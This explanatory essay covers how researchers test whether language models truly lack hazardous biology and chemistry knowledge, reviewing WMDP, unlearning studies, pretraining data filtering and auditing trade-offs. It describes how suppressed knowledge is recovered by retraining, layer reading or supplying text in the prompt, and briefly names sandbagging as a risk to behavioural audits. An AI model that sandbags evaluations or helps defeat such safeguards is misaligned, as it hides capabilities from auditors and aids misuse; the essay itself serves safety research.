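Claims that a model lacks dangerous knowledge often rest on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024. The questions serve as proxies by asking about harmless knowledge close to the dangerous kind, so researchers can publish them and use them to measure whether unlearning has worked.

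In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. A model could appear to have dangerous knowledge because it had learned how people write exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second version that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the options.

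A model could score exactly 25% on the 868 questions and still know some of the answers. Chance could move a guesser's score by about 3 percentage points either way, so a model that knew about 4% of the answers (roughly 33) and guessed the rest could still score 25%. The questions also cover only what their writers thought to include, so the benchmark has the same availability bias as any fixed test.

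### Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

*K-Bench* (2026) tests 13 unlearning methods and divides them into two families. Some change the weights, for example by training the model to predict the unwanted text badly. Others leave the weights alone and alter the prompt, the activations or the output while the model runs. These address only what the model will say and can leave the knowledge intact. According to *K-Bench*, when a method changes the weights, a model that then fails a set of questions is usually assumed to have lost the knowledge.

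In 2023, Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran an early test of that assumption. They edited individual facts out of GPT-J, an open model, then tried to recover them by reading its intermediate layers with the logit lens and by rewording the questions. An attack counted as successful if the supposedly deleted answer appeared in a short list of candidates, which happened 38% of the time. The edits had changed the model's final answer but left traces of the old one in earlier layers.

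Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the finished weights should be no different, except by chance, from what they would have been had the other answer been true. In symbols,

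*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

Here θ stands for the original weights, *U* for the unlearning procedure and *Y* for the answer. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a practical test. They divided a set of facts into five groups, chosen so that knowing some of the facts would not help anyone guess the rest. One set consisted of 20th-century events and their years. They applied unlearning to all five groups, retrained the model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. If the model then answered correctly, it must have kept the answers, because the retraining had not supplied them. They measured the

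recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

The researchers mainly used Llama 3 8B and tried three kinds of unlearning. The first trained the model to predict the unwanted facts badly while preserving its predictions of other text. The second, RMU, which had been released with WMDP, disrupts the model's activations on harmful prompts. The third trained the model on wrong answers. For facts learned in ordinary training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that left other abilities largely intact. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, retraining brought back much of the knowledge it was meant to remove.

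The 88% overstates the share of facts recovered, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of about 53%. Subtracting 25 points from each score for guessing leaves 28 of the original 35 points, or about 80% of the knowledge.

The result was different when the researchers fine-tuned the model on randomly generated birthdays and then tried to make it forget them. For two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above chance. An unlearning method that works on planted facts may therefore fail on knowledge from ordinary training, which is what an auditor usually cares about.

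The test can show that knowledge remains, but it can't prove that it is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that retraining might not bring back the fifth group if the model hid each fact in a different part of the network. In their one attempt at fine-grained hiding, accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining raised it to 83%, so the test still detected the knowledge. The method also needs facts that can't be guessed from one another, so it doesn't work for skills.

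O'Brien and colleagues found a simpler sign of suppression. They tested circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text. The protection worked well on their biology questions at first, but it quickly failed when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Those articles were not about dangerous biology, so the model must already have had the knowledge.

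### Removing the text before training

A developer can instead try to stop a model from learning dangerous facts by removing the relevant text from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter searched each document for terms from a blocklist. The stricter version removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which could clear them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

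On the questions that didn't show the answer options, the filtered models scored near chance. They showed no apparent overall loss of abilities unrelated to biology, such as common sense and text comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected by the best earlier methods, and training on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge at all.

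The blocklist probably suited the WMDP questions better than it would suit dangerous knowledge in general, because it came from documents that WMDP's developers had collected. The models were also weak by current standards, and a stronger one might work out some missing facts from the biology left in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, but they expect that finding good training text would be harder.

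Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, as it might if the model had a search tool. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and text supplied in the prompt. So even if an audit shows that the weights lack a fact, the model may still help someone use it. The extra risk may be small if the person could find and understand the same text without the model.

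Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the model's lead over random guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which means two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy. They did not test whether retraining or text in the prompt would restore the dangerous abilities.

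The experiment also showed how hard it is to check a filter. One classifier was the best at recognising harmful documents in a test with artificial examples, but it made the result slightly worse when Anthropic added it to the real filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

A filter that removes whole documents can miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless article. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous capabilities. A sparse autoencoder helped them label medical tokens, and they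 used the labels to train a classifier that needs little compute. The autoencoder's dictionary of features didn't have to be complete to be useful for this.

They measured the effect as an equivalent loss of computing power. The largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, and its scores on other subjects did not noticeably fall. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging. But a model that predicts medical text as well as a much smaller one still knows some medicine, so filtering greatly reduced the model's medical knowledge without removing all of it.

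Searching a model's training data gives an auditor evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, so sandbagging can't affect the result. Outsiders can rarely use this evidence, though. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of an open model. In the same article, Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, says that companies reveal very little about such work.

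### What an inventory could add

An inventory taken from a model's internals could help auditors decide where to ask more questions. A dictionary feature or a word in a lens's list might point to a subject that nobody had put in a question set. This would not prove that the model knows anything dangerous about that subject. To find out, an auditor would have to sample answers by asking a helpful-only version of the model for details, then have an expert check them.

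An inventory could also help to check unlearning. If an internal method finds a fact both before and after unlearning, the procedure has probably only hidden the fact, provided that the fact comes from the model rather than from the method itself. Failing to find the fact afterwards is weaker evidence that it was removed. Deeb and Roger note that probes did poorly on models treated with RMU even though users could still extract the supposedly missing information. RMU disrupts the activations that a probe reads, so the probe can fail while the knowledge remains in the weights.

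The models from *Deep Ignorance* could make such checks more reliable. O'Brien and colleagues released filtered and unfiltered versions, which differ mainly in whether they learned the filtered subjects. If a verbalizer describes the same dangerous fact from the activations of both, it is probably drawing on the prompt or its own knowledge. The filtered models could also serve as a baseline for retraining. Deeb and Roger object to measuring how fast a model relearns something, because nobody knows how long relearning would take if the knowledge were gone. A filtered model of the same design would provide an estimate, and an unlearned model that relearned much faster would probably still contain some of the knowledge.

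An empty result is weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, because internal methods miss so much. Suppose a method reports a dangerous topic 30% of the time if the model knows about it and 2% of the time if it doesn't. A hit multiplies the odds that the model knows about the topic by 0.30 / 0.02 = 15, while a miss lowers them only to 0.70 / 0.98, or about 71%, of their previous value. The table shows the effect on two starting estimates.

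| Chance that the model knows, before the test | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 2** | 94% | 42% |
| **1 in 200** | 7% | 1 in 280 |

A miss barely changes either estimate. The lower starting estimate is so low that even after a hit, the model probably doesn't know the topic. The 30% is also likely too high for the topics that matter most, because hazardous technical details are rare in ordinary text and, under the frequency rule for dictionaries, rare concepts are the least likely to have a feature.

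A stronger case that the knowledge is absent would combine kinds of evidence that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. An auditor could search the training data, question a helpful-only model, and retrain the audited model to see whether it regains the knowledge faster than a model trained on filtered data learns it. An internal inventory would add a little to this evidence. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier papers arguing that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that it really lacks a capability. But their own results depend on the attacks they tried, and a better attack might succeed.

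### The danger of publishing the list

An accurate inventory of a model's dangerous knowledge could itself be dangerous. If it contained complete facts, readers would no longer need the model to get them. A list of topics would reveal less, but an attacker could still use it to choose which model to target and what to ask about. A list of what the model doesn't know could also help an attacker choose which documents to put in the prompt.

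A detailed list could also serve as training material. O'Brien and colleagues report that WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and argue that the difficulty of collecting good text may protect a filtered model from retraining. An auditor who gathered and checked thousands of hazardous facts would have done much of that work for an attacker.

Researchers already hold back some material for this reason. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but not the text they had filtered out, and people have to apply for access to WMDP's collection of biology papers. Anthropic redacted parts of its August 2026 risk report before publishing it. An auditor could publish the methods, the number of items found and the estimated error rates, and keep the entries confidential. The public would have to trust whoever had seen the list. A developer's claim that its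 model lacks dangerous knowledge would therefore be more convincing if an independent assessor could inspect the entries and repeat some of the tests.
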